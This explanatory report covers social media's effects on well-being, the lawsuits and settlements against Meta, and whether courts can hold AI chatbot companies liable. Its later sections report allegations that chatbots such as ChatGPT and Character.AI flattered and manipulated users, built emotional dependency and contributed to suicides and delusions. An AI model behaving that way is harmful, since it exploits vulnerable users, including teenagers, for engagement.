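An experiment before the 2018 US midterm elections found that four weeks without Facebook improved people's well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations. Two of the economists who ran it also helped lead the largest experiment on quitting, before the 2020 election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes this larger study of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The others got $25 to stay off for one week, so that everyone had the experience of quitting for a study.

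People who left Facebook for the full six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, enough to move someone from the middle of a group past about 2% of its members. Psychological treatments improve emotional state by about 0.27 standard deviations on average, according to an analysis the researchers cite. People who left Instagram improved by 0.041 standard deviations. The Instagram improvement seemed larger among women aged 18 to 24, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

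The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) objected to enthusiastic accounts of these results because the Instagram effect is not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested. That is correct, but the adjustment covers 61 outcomes, most of them about politics. Someone who only ever wanted to know about emotional state could reasonably use the unadjusted result, which is significant (*p* = 0.016). Both effects are small, which is a better reason for caution.

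People who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other phone apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it on them. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people swap Instagram for something like TikTok or a game, but little about what happens when they spend less time on their phones.

### The dispute over teenagers

The mental health of young Americans worsened as social media spread. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) cites a national survey in which the number of people aged 18 to 23 reporting a recent episode of major depression rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge attribute much of the decline to smartphones and social media. Others, such as the psychologist Candice Odgers, think the evidence for this is weak.

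Part of the dispute is about how strongly social media use correlates with teenagers' well-being. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski calculated that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and Twenge object that this figure combines girls with boys and social media with television. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at up to 0.2, or 4% of the variation.

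Even the larger figure doesn't show that social media causes depression, because unhappy teenagers may spend more time online. This is the most serious problem for Haidt and Twenge's side, and the large quitting experiments can't solve it because they recruited only adults. The sceptics have a problem too, because widespread use of social media, like that of chatbots, could make non-users lonelier, and a study comparing them with users would miss that harm.

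Braghieri and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing whole colleges. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, and a long-running survey asked students about their mental health throughout that period. The researchers compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that did not have it yet. Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which they equate to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%.

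The effects were strongest among students the researchers expected to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those living off campus. Facebook then had profiles and lists of friends but no news feed. If the result is right, comparison with peers was enough to do harm without engagement ranking.

Dean Eckles, a researcher who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, doubts that the colleges were similar enough for this comparison. He notes in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) that Facebook started at places like Harvard and reached many community colleges last. Students at the first colleges already had worse mental health, by about as much as the estimated effect. The method relies on the assumption that, without Facebook, distress would have risen by the same amount everywhere. If it would instead have risen by a fifth everywhere, from 10 to 12 points at the early colleges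 and from 5 to 6 at the late ones, the extra point at the early colleges would be wrongly counted as an effect of Facebook.

Without the first group of colleges, the estimate falls to 0.059 and is no longer statistically significant. Braghieri and colleagues replied that dropping this group could bias the result downwards, because its students had used Facebook longest and longer use seems to do more harm. They also compared students at the same college who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time, which avoids Eckles's main objection but relies on other assumptions. The study remains some of the best evidence that social media does harm, but it covers college students 20 years ago and doesn't show how TikTok affects 13-year-olds.

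### The collective trap

People might keep using a product that makes them worse off because it is even worse to be the only one without it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students, using real payments. They asked three questions:

1. How much money would you need to leave the platform for four weeks while everyone else stays?
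2. How much would you need if the other participating students at your university were leaving too?
3. Would you want payment for everyone, including you, to leave together, or would you pay to make it happen?

| Average answer | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leave when others are leaving | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone leaves together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

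By this last measure, 60% of TikTok's users and 46% of Instagram's would have been better off if the platform did not exist. The researchers' formula separates the two reasons for staying:

value of staying = value of the product's existence + cost of being left out

For TikTok, this gives 55 = −24 + 79. The total is positive because the average student would lose $79 by being left out, even though TikTok's existence makes them $24 worse off. Many students said they stayed because they were afraid of missing out.

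The collective payments depended on a mass deactivation, which the students thought had only about a 45% chance of happening. But those who thought it more likely gave even more negative valuations. The result weakens the argument that a product must be good for people because they choose to use it. It also suggests that experiments in which people quit alone could understate the benefit of everyone quitting.

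### What the companies' own research found

The documents from Haugen also included research on teenagers. A 2019 presentation at Instagram included the line, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook answered that this figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems it had asked about, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who had the problem more often said that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. Both claims rest on asking teenagers what caused their feelings, which people are poor at judging.

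According to a brief by US school districts suing Meta, made public in November 2025, the company and the survey firm Nielsen asked people to leave Facebook for a week in a 2020 study called Project Mercury. Those who left reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project without publishing the results. One employee compared keeping such findings quiet to what tobacco companies had done. Meta said it ended the study because the method was flawed, and that the districts had selected quotations to mislead.

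People who quit an app for a study may well expect to feel better and answer accordingly, so Meta's objection to the method is reasonable. But Allcott and colleagues, who included Meta employees, reduced that problem by having the comparison group quit briefly too, and still found a small benefit. A flaw in a first study is also a reason to run a better one or to publish with a warning, especially when outsiders can't easily repeat the study.

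Chatbot companies now use break reminders, and TikTok has tested a similar safeguard. Its internal documents, which reporters read in 2024 because of faulty redactions in a lawsuit by Kentucky, describe a test of a prompt that appeared after an hour of use. Teenagers' average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107. TikTok said the state had taken outdated documents out of context and pointed to its other protections for teenagers. The test shows that introducing a break reminder is poor evidence that a company has reduced anyone's use, though it doesn't show that reminders fail in chatbots.

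### How far does this carry over to chatbots?

A chatbot's usefulness doesn't depend much on whether one's friends use it, so the collective trap is probably weaker than for social media. When Bursztyn and colleagues repeated their experiment with map apps, students valued the apps' existence highly and showed no sign of being trapped. Asking ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet is much like looking up a route. But competition could create a different trap. A student who would rather write essays unaided may use a chatbot because classmates do and the teacher grades them against one another. Asking the same three questions about ChatGPT could show how common this is.

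A chatbot company trains the model that writes the replies, while a feed can promote only what somebody has posted. The company therefore has more control over the content than Facebook ever had, and can correct it more directly. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering model within days, but Facebook had to wait for political parties to change their habits. Short trials are also somewhat more informative about chatbots than about feeds, because trials of feeds miss how millions of people slowly adapt what they write to the algorithm.

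Chatbots are harder for outsiders to observe than social media. Milli and colleagues could collect public tweets and compare the algorithm's selection with a simple alternative. Each chatbot conversation is private and different, so researchers have to send their own prompts or persuade users to share their records. Outside trials of chatbots also face the problem that Bagchi and colleagues found in the 2020 experiment. If a company changes its model halfway through a trial, the researchers may never find out. Researchers can avoid this by running their own copy of an open model, but then they aren't testing the product that most people use.

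Chatbots are also more useful for work than social media. Giving up Instagram mostly meant using other apps, whereas giving up ChatGPT can mean losing a tutor or a programming assistant. The case for keeping people away from chatbots altogether is therefore weaker than the case for keeping them off social media. But their usefulness does much less to justify flattery, which a company can reduce without making its chatbot worse at these tasks.

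In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm off did not undo its effects, because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. Studies that ask people to stop using a chatbot could miss lasting effects for a similar reason. Someone who has spent a year with a flattering chatbot may still have the expectations it created after two weeks without it, in which case the trial would show no effect.

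## What did courts and lawmakers do about social media?

In the United States, lawsuits have forced bigger changes on social media companies than legislation has. For about 25 years, the law protected platforms from most claims over what their users posted, so plaintiffs began to sue over how the companies designed their products and what they told the public. In 2026 Meta lost two trials over harm to young people, then agreed to pay dozens of states up to $17.1 billion and to limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram. Europe and Australia relied on legislation and got their first binding rules sooner than the United States did.

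### How Section 230 blocked claims about content

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. A service that never removed anything would have faced less legal risk. Congress fixed this in 1996 with Section 230, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content provided by others.

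Judges read Section 230 broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that it protected the company even when it had been warned that posts were false. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their families argued that Facebook's algorithms had recommended the group's posts to people likely to sympathise. The court held that choosing which posts to show to whom is part of publishing, so the law protected Facebook. These rulings left little room to sue over a feed that made a teenager miserable, because the feed consisted of other people's posts.

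*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) showed a way around this. Snapchat had a filter that displayed how fast the user was moving, and three young men died in a high-speed crash shortly after one of them opened it. Their parents argued that the filter encouraged speeding. An appeals court let the case proceed because Snap had built the filter itself, and the alleged danger didn't depend on what anyone posted.

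### Suing over the design

After *Lemmon*, plaintiffs relied mainly on four kinds of claim.

| Claim | What the plaintiff argues | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The product was unreasonably dangerous and could have been safer | Damages |
| Failure to warn | The company knew of a risk and didn't tell users | Damages |
| Consumer protection | The company deceived the public or treated it unfairly | Penalties and changes in conduct |
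| Public nuisance | The company harmed the health or safety of a whole community | Money or measures to repair the harm |

The last two are better suited to aggregate effects. A person who claims that Instagram caused her depression has to show that it harmed her, but a state that accuses Meta of lying about the risks doesn't have to identify which teenagers Instagram harmed.

Thousands of these suits ended up before Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California. In November 2023 she ruled on the alleged defects one by one. She allowed some claims, such as those over weak parental controls and accounts that were hard to delete. She held that Section 230 blocked design claims over endless feeds, engagement-driven algorithms and the lack of default time limits or night-time blocks, but plaintiffs could still argue that the companies should have warned people about these features.

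The states began a joint investigation of Instagram in 2021 and sued Meta in 2023. In a later order, published by FindLaw, Gonzalez Rogers let much of their consumer-protection case continue, finding that Meta's alleged "yearslong public campaign of deception" fell under state laws against deceptive practices. At trial, California's lawyer accused Meta of getting users hooked, keeping them on its apps, collecting their data and concealing the harm, according to Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement* (2026).

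### The first verdicts

*K.G.M. v. Meta* was the first of the private suits to reach a verdict. It was a bellwether trial in Los Angeles, a test case that helps the parties to similar suits judge what theirs are worth. The plaintiff, Kaley, started watching YouTube at six and sued at 17. She said that infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations had made her a compulsive user and contributed to her anxiety, depression and distorted view of her body. Meta blamed turmoil in her family. YouTube denied that its features were addictive or that it was social media. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial.

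On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in designing their apps. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, of which Meta has to pay 70%. The trial judge rejected the companies' attempts to overturn the verdict in June, and both appealed in July.

Six million dollars is a trivial sum for either company, but about 1,600 plaintiffs have similar suits in the California proceedings alone. At $6 million each, those would cost $9.6 billion. The next jury might award nothing, but the risk of losses on that scale shows why companies settle. The verdict does little to resolve the scientific dispute, because a jury can correctly find that an app badly hurt one girl even if its average effect on girls is close to zero.

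Critics think the distinction between design and content is a trick. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, imagines an Instagram with the same scrolling, autoplay and notifications, where every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would get hooked, so the suits are really about the posts. The legal scholar Eric Goldman argues that arranging other people's posts is an editorial decision. The critics have a good point about ranking, which does nothing without posts to rank, but their argument is weaker for notifications, because one sent at 2 a.m. can wake a child whatever it is about.

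School districts sued, saying they had to spend more on pupils' mental health. In May 2026, Meta settled the first case due for trial, brought by Breathitt County in Kentucky. The plaintiffs' lawyers told Bloomberg Law that they would continue to pursue the claims of 1,200 other districts (*Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit*). Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether a school can recover such costs.

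New Mexico sued Meta separately and won at trial. In early August 2026 a court there ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harms to young people. This is the closest an American court has come to making a social media company repair damage to a population.

### Meta's settlement with the states

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland in mid-August, as a test of the wider group's claims. Meta settled on 26 August, before Mark Zuckerberg had to testify, and admitted no wrongdoing. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the next day, according to an update to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026).

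Fifty-one governments probably joined the settlement with Meta, though sources differ. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) counts 51 attorneys general, and JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* reports the same total, made up of 47 states, three territories and the District of Columbia. Meta's announcement and a list from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, both give 52. The EFF list includes Guam as a fourth territory, but the agreement's own list does not. Florida, New Mexico and Texas are not parties.

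Texas made its own deal for more than $1 billion, so some reports put the total at about $18 billion. Of the $17.1 billion in the main deal, about $5.3 billion depends on what Meta's rivals do, so a little under $12 billion is guaranteed. Meta will pay in annual instalments over ten years.

#### Limits on time

Most of the obligations last ten years and apply to users under 18 in the participating states and territories. By default, these users get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, and can't use either between midnight and 6 a.m., except for messages. Videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two-hour limit. Meta must mute most of their notifications during school hours and interrupt them after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day. It must also hide the number of likes and offer a feed that isn't personalised.

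The interruptions may achieve little, since a similar prompt on TikTok barely reduced teenagers' use. A limit that a teenager can't lift without a parent is much stronger. The optional feed will probably have less effect. Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, says in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026) that very few people ever change such a setting.

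Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in 2023 that, under Section 230, the absence of measures such as the time limits and night-time block couldn't count as a design defect. By negotiating, the states got measures they might not have been able to win in court.

#### Checking ages

Teenagers could easily avoid these limits by entering an earlier date of birth, so Meta must estimate every user's age, including adults', within a year. If it uses a commercially available method, it may mistake at most 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults. For methods Meta develops itself, the maximums start at 14% and 7% and fall to 10% and 5% after two years.

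EFF notes that there is no limit on the opposite mistake of classing adults as teenagers. If Meta did this to 2% of 200 million adults (both numbers are invented), four million people would have to appeal or accept a teenager's account. New users who haven't gone through an age check within 14 days also get a teenager's account, whatever age they gave.

#### The auditor

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and will report to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations aren't binding. New Mexico's court order doesn't provide for such an auditor, according to Swift (2026).

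The public may not learn much from the audits. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that studies online platforms, says in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. JURIST reports that there will be public summaries. The full reports could be confidential even if summaries are published, but outside researchers won't be able to check the data from a summary.

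It is also unclear what the auditor will measure. The lawyer Matthew Lawrence told Hendrix that the auditor seems to check whether Meta has introduced the promised features, not whether compulsive use has fallen. Cooper thinks the agreement allows the auditor to measure harm, for example by checking whether teenagers sleep better, if the committee includes this in the auditor's work plan. Otherwise, Meta could comply fully for ten years without anyone knowing whether the agreement had helped.

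#### What depends on rivals

The remaining $5.3 billion and some stricter limits depend on YouTube, TikTok and Snap accepting similar obligations, whether through their own settlements, under a law, or voluntarily with someone verifying that they comply.

| | Now | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across both apps | One hour on each app |
| Night-time block | Six hours | Nine hours |
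| Meta's payments under the main deal | A little under $12 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

The stricter daily limit would halve the time of a teenager who uses only Instagram, but would not reduce the time of one who already splits two hours equally between the apps.

In its announcement, Meta names only YouTube and TikTok. It says that each would also have to pay, and that half of Meta's remaining money depends on each company's payment. Snap may be missing because the payment condition applies only to companies with annual profits above $10 billion, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture*.

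A new, similar app can count as a rival that must also accept the terms if it has at least five million teenage users and keeps users on it for at least 30 minutes a day, four months in a row. If it doesn't accept them, the condition of industry-wide adoption could fail. This rule protects Meta from losing teenagers to an unrestricted newcomer, but Lawrence worries that it will also make it harder for a platform with a healthier business model to get started.

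Companies often say they would act if their competitors did too, and this agreement makes that promise enforceable. Platformer calls the arrangement a "prisoner's dilemma" and argues that Congress should decide such matters instead of a "social media cartel". But the clause gives legislators a reason to act. Cooper points out that if even one state passed equivalent rules, teenagers across the country could benefit.

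#### What the settlement leaves alone

Under the agreement, the personalised feed remains the default, infinite scroll stays, and adults get no new protections. The agreement doesn't create a general duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. It also doesn't end the suits by individuals and school districts. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta was trying to "stop the bleeding" from those suits and would fail.

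The settlement was written to deal with feeds, but a chatbot can hold someone's attention without one. The main obligations concern Facebook and Instagram as social media platforms, so they probably don't cover Meta's separate AI app. A chatbot inside Instagram is harder to classify. The time limits exempt messaging, so if talking to a chatbot counts as messaging, a teenager who has used up the two hours could keep talking to one.

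### Was it a good deal?

Many people called the settlement social media's "Big Tobacco" moment, after the deals that American states made with cigarette companies in the 1990s. *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (Maryland Attorney General, 2026) describes it as one of the largest state consumer-protection settlements outside those deals. Cooper thinks the comparison makes the process sound too quick, because the tobacco agreement took four decades of litigation. Lawrence notes that the states are largely free to spend the money as they like, as they were with the tobacco money, some of which went on things like gymnasiums for the police.

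Meta can easily afford the payment. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, a group that brings cases against technology companies, calls it "a rounding error", and Fortune compares it to a 1% tax. Spread over ten years, the $17.1 billion comes to $1.7 billion a year, a little under 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of around $200 billion. The limits on teenagers' time could matter more to Meta than the money, since they reduce the number of ads it can show and make teenagers less likely to form habits that last into adulthood.

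New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, objects that the deal leaves out protections his state won at trial, according to Fortune's *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026). His complaint is reasonable, but the other states got a long list of design changes within days of starting a trial, without risking a loss or years of appeals.

EFF opposes the settlement for different reasons. It argues that checking everyone's age threatens anonymity, and that the deal makes Meta collect more information about teenagers when it should collect less. A teenager can loosen the restrictions only by linking the account to a parent's, which lets the parent see the usernames of the teenager's contacts and of people who message the teenager. This could be dangerous for a gay teenager with hostile parents, though it is tolerable for most families.

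EFF also fears that attorneys general will use the agreement to police speech. The content rules are mostly Meta's existing ones, but the states can now enforce them. Meta has used its rule on restricted goods to remove information about abortion medication, and an attorney general who opposes abortion might press Meta to remove more. No one has shown that this is happening, and the states' main complaint was about compulsive use. Still, an agreement that covered only time limits and notifications would have reduced this risk.

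The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, lists similar criticisms in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, including that the deal imposes changes "the government could never legislate". California provides an example of this.

### Laws on feeds and ages

California passed a law in 2024 that restricts personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued on free-speech grounds. The Supreme Court had found in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), another of the group's cases, that a platform expresses itself when it selects posts according to its own standards. But the court did not decide whether free-speech protection also covers an algorithm that responds only to what users do, as engagement ranking largely does.

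In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand but blocked the part that required platforms to hide like counts from minors by default. Meta has now agreed to do this. Courts have split on laws that restrict who may open an account. Federal judges struck down parental-consent laws in Arkansas and Ohio in 2025, while the Supreme Court let a similar law in Mississippi take effect during an appeal. Congress has struggled to agree on a comparable law. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, which included a duty of care, by 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House didn't vote on it before the session ended.

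The European Union regulates design more directly. Since August 2023, its Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to users, including to their mental well-being. In 2024 the European Commission investigated TikTok Lite, an app that gave people points for watching videos, and within about three and a half months TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the points scheme from the EU. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's main app also broke the law, because of features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. TikTok rejected this view. Jain notes that the EU has objected to features that Meta's American settlement leaves in place.

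Australia went furthest. Since 10 December 2025, it has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. By mid-January the government reported that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many children must have had several accounts, and some could have opened new ones since. The figure shows that the companies acted, but not how many children stopped using social media or whether they were better off.

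Australia's ban applies to everyone under 16 at once, so a child who leaves Instagram shouldn't be the only one missing out. Most experiments can't test that situation. But the ban's effects are hard to measure because no Australian children of the same age are exempt. Researchers can compare children just under and just over 16, but the two groups are friends with one another, so the ban could affect both.

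### How long it took

A fair starting point is September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal published Instagram's research on teenage girls. Counting from the company's 2019 presentation would add about two years to each figure.

| Route | First binding result | Time since September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| EU law | August 2023: large platforms must assess and reduce risks | 1 year 11 months |
| EU investigation | August 2024: TikTok must drop its rewards scheme | 2 years 11 months |
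| Australian law | December 2025: no accounts for under-16s | 4 years 3 months |
| Private lawsuit | March 2026: damages for K.G.M., now under appeal | 4 years 6 months |
| New Mexico's lawsuit | August 2026: money to reduce harm | 4 years 11 months |
| Other states' lawsuits | August 2026: limits on teenagers' use | 4 years 11 months |

Europe's duty took effect first but was the least specific. Platforms there had to reduce risks from 2023, but the Commission didn't give even a preliminary view on whether infinite scroll was one of those risks until 2026. American states acted later and set limits in exact numbers of hours. By the time the new limits arrived, a girl who was 13 when the Journal published Instagram's research was 17 or 18, so they came too late for almost all of her time as a teenager on the app.

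## Can courts hold AI companies liable for harm across a population?

Courts can hold AI companies liable for such harm, but suits by injured users work poorly when the harm is slight or spread over many people. A user who sues has to show that the chatbot probably harmed them in particular, and evidence that it modestly raised the rate of a common problem doesn't show that for any one user. States are better placed, because they can seek penalties for misleading the public, or money to repair damage to a community, without identifying each victim. Dozens of suits against AI companies were pending in late 2026, but none seems to have produced a verdict about a chatbot's effects on users' mental health.

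### What a plaintiff has to prove

In an ordinary American negligence suit, the plaintiff must prove a duty, a breach of it, causation and damage. In a design-defect claim, the plaintiff must prove a defect in the product instead of a breach.

| Element | What the plaintiff must show | Difficulty with slight, widespread harm |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The company had to take reasonable care to avoid this kind of harm | Unclear for people who never used the chatbot |
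| Breach or defect | The company was careless, or the design was unreasonably dangerous | Fairly small, since data on many users is good evidence |
| Causation | The plaintiff would probably not have been harmed otherwise | Large, since no one knows who would have stayed well |
| Damage | The plaintiff suffered an injury the law recognises | Large, since slightly more loneliness rarely counts |

In a Florida suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI disputes that it has a duty to non-users. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI answers that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. The husband or friend of someone attached to a chatbot would probably face a similar argument if they sued.

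A design defect is easier to prove than harm to a particular user. In many states, the jury weighs a design's risks against its benefits and considers whether a safer design was feasible. A company that A/B tests two chatbot personalities has already built an alternative design. A large study finding that the more flattering version caused more crises and was no more useful would be strong evidence of a defect, but it wouldn't show which users the flattery had harmed.

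Courts are reluctant to compensate people for distress caused by carelessness unless they also suffer a physical injury or a serious illness. Even if a court compensated someone for being slightly lonelier for a year, the sum would probably be too small to cover a lawyer's fees.

### The causation gap

Suppose that a chatbot raises the rate of some disorder by 26%, about as much as the slight shift in the loneliness example did. (This is an illustration. No one has measured such a rise for a real chatbot.) For every 100 people who would have had the disorder anyway, 126 now have it, so the share of cases due to the chatbot is

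0.26 ÷ 1.26 = 21%

If one of the 126 sues and has no evidence except this statistic, the chance that the chatbot caused their disorder is 21%. Civil courts require proof that it "more likely than not" did, meaning a probability over 50%. So all 126 people would lose on this evidence, although the company caused 26 of the cases. With hundreds of millions of users, a company could cause millions of cases and win every such suit.

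| Rise in the rate | Cases, for every 100 expected | Share due to the product | Result on statistics alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 126 | 21% | Every claim fails |
| 100% | 200 | 50% | Every claim fails |
| 110% | 210 | 52% | Every claim succeeds |

In the last row, the rule makes the company pay too much rather than too little, because it pays all 210 people after harming 110. Some American courts apply the rule quite strictly. In 1995 a federal appeals court rejected claims that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects, partly because the plaintiffs' experts couldn't show that the drug more than doubled the risk.

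The 21% may also be too low. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out that this calculation counts only the excess cases. If a chatbot brings on an illness years earlier in people who would eventually have had it anyway, it has harmed them too, but a study that counts cases over a lifetime would miss that harm.

#### What individual evidence can add

Plaintiffs rarely rely on statistics alone. Suppose that 23 of the 126 had no history of mental illness and developed a delusion that first appeared in the chatbot's replies. If those 23 include 13 of the 26 people whom the chatbot made ill and 10 of the other 100, then the chatbot caused 57% of the cases that fit this pattern, and each of the 23 could now win.

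Chatbot users may find it easier than smokers to prove that a product harmed them, because their conversations leave a transcript. But if courts rely on transcripts, they will mostly compensate people who had dramatic conversations. Someone who slowly stopped calling friends may have been harmed just as much, but their chat history might contain only recipes and small talk.

California's usual test is whether the product was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which lets a plaintiff win even if there were other causes. The jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* could accept that Kaley had troubles at home and still find Meta and Google liable. But the plaintiff still has to show that the product was probably a substantial factor, so the test doesn't make up for statistics that can't show this.

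One solution would be for the company to pay each of the 126 people 21% of their damages. It would pay almost exactly the cost of the 26 cases it caused, although most of the money would go to people it hadn't harmed. The legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed this kind of proportional liability in 1984. Britain's highest court adopted a version in 2006 for an asbestos-related cancer, but Parliament quickly replaced it with full compensation for those victims. American courts have mostly continued to award either full damages or none.

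### Suits by users and their families

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem human and to make children dependent on them, and that her son had withdrawn from the rest of his life. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

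In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the chats. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. So no jury decided whether the design had caused the death of Garcia's son, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

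Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that GPT-4o's memory, expressions of empathy and constant validation made Adam dependent on ChatGPT and drew him away from his family. They later also alleged that OpenAI had loosened its rules on conversations about self-harm to increase engagement.

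OpenAI denied responsibility. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and got around its safeguards, that he had shown signs of risk for years beforehand, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The second argument raises the background-rate problem for a single person, since Adam might have come to harm without ChatGPT, and a jury would have to take it seriously. The misuse argument is weaker, because OpenAI had said that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and a company that measures how often people return can hardly call such conversations unforeseeable.

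Many of the suits in California's state courts are now part of a coordinated proceeding called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, says it will address claims of product liability, negligence and deception over GPT-4o. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the group and its partners had already filed a dozen suits when they filed four more on 14 October 2026.

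One of the new suits concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His family's lawyers allege that months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering, and that OpenAI designed the product "to maximize engagement". They say that Mathias had no history of mental health issues and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If a court accepts this, such evidence about an individual can outweigh weak statistics, although it is hard to rule out every other cause of a suicide. In two other suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that sustained manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which they are now recovering.

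Coordination lets one judge handle shared questions, such as what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o, and saves each family from obtaining the same documents separately. But each plaintiff still has a separate claim and must prove what caused their own injury. Coordination therefore makes it cheaper to sue over serious harms, but not much easier to sue over minor ones.

### Suits by states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint has ten counts, names Sam Altman personally and asks the court to find that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that the state blames ChatGPT for contributing to mass shootings and driving users to suicide, and that the penalties could reach billions of dollars.

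The parties spent the first few months disputing which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court in July, arguing that a count about children's data depended on federal law. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary order to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). That request was still pending in mid-November.

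On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming its products were safe. The states also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency. They further allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

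OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants policies that cover the whole industry instead of one company. In August, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger guardrails and parental controls. The Platformer article *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but one of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. The Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued OpenAI.

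Most of the states' examples are rare, grave harms, such as suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice. Engagement matters in these suits mainly as a motive. Focusing on grave harms is sensible, since a jury can understand a teenager's death more easily than a shift of 0.1 standard deviations. But a state could win without a court considering whether ChatGPT makes the average user lonelier.

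### Does the law protect a chatbot's replies?

Section 230 covers only content provided by someone else, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content counts as a provider of it. A social network can say that a user wrote the harmful post, but a chatbot company built and trained the system that wrote the harmful reply. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said it wasn't meant to cover such replies, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023.

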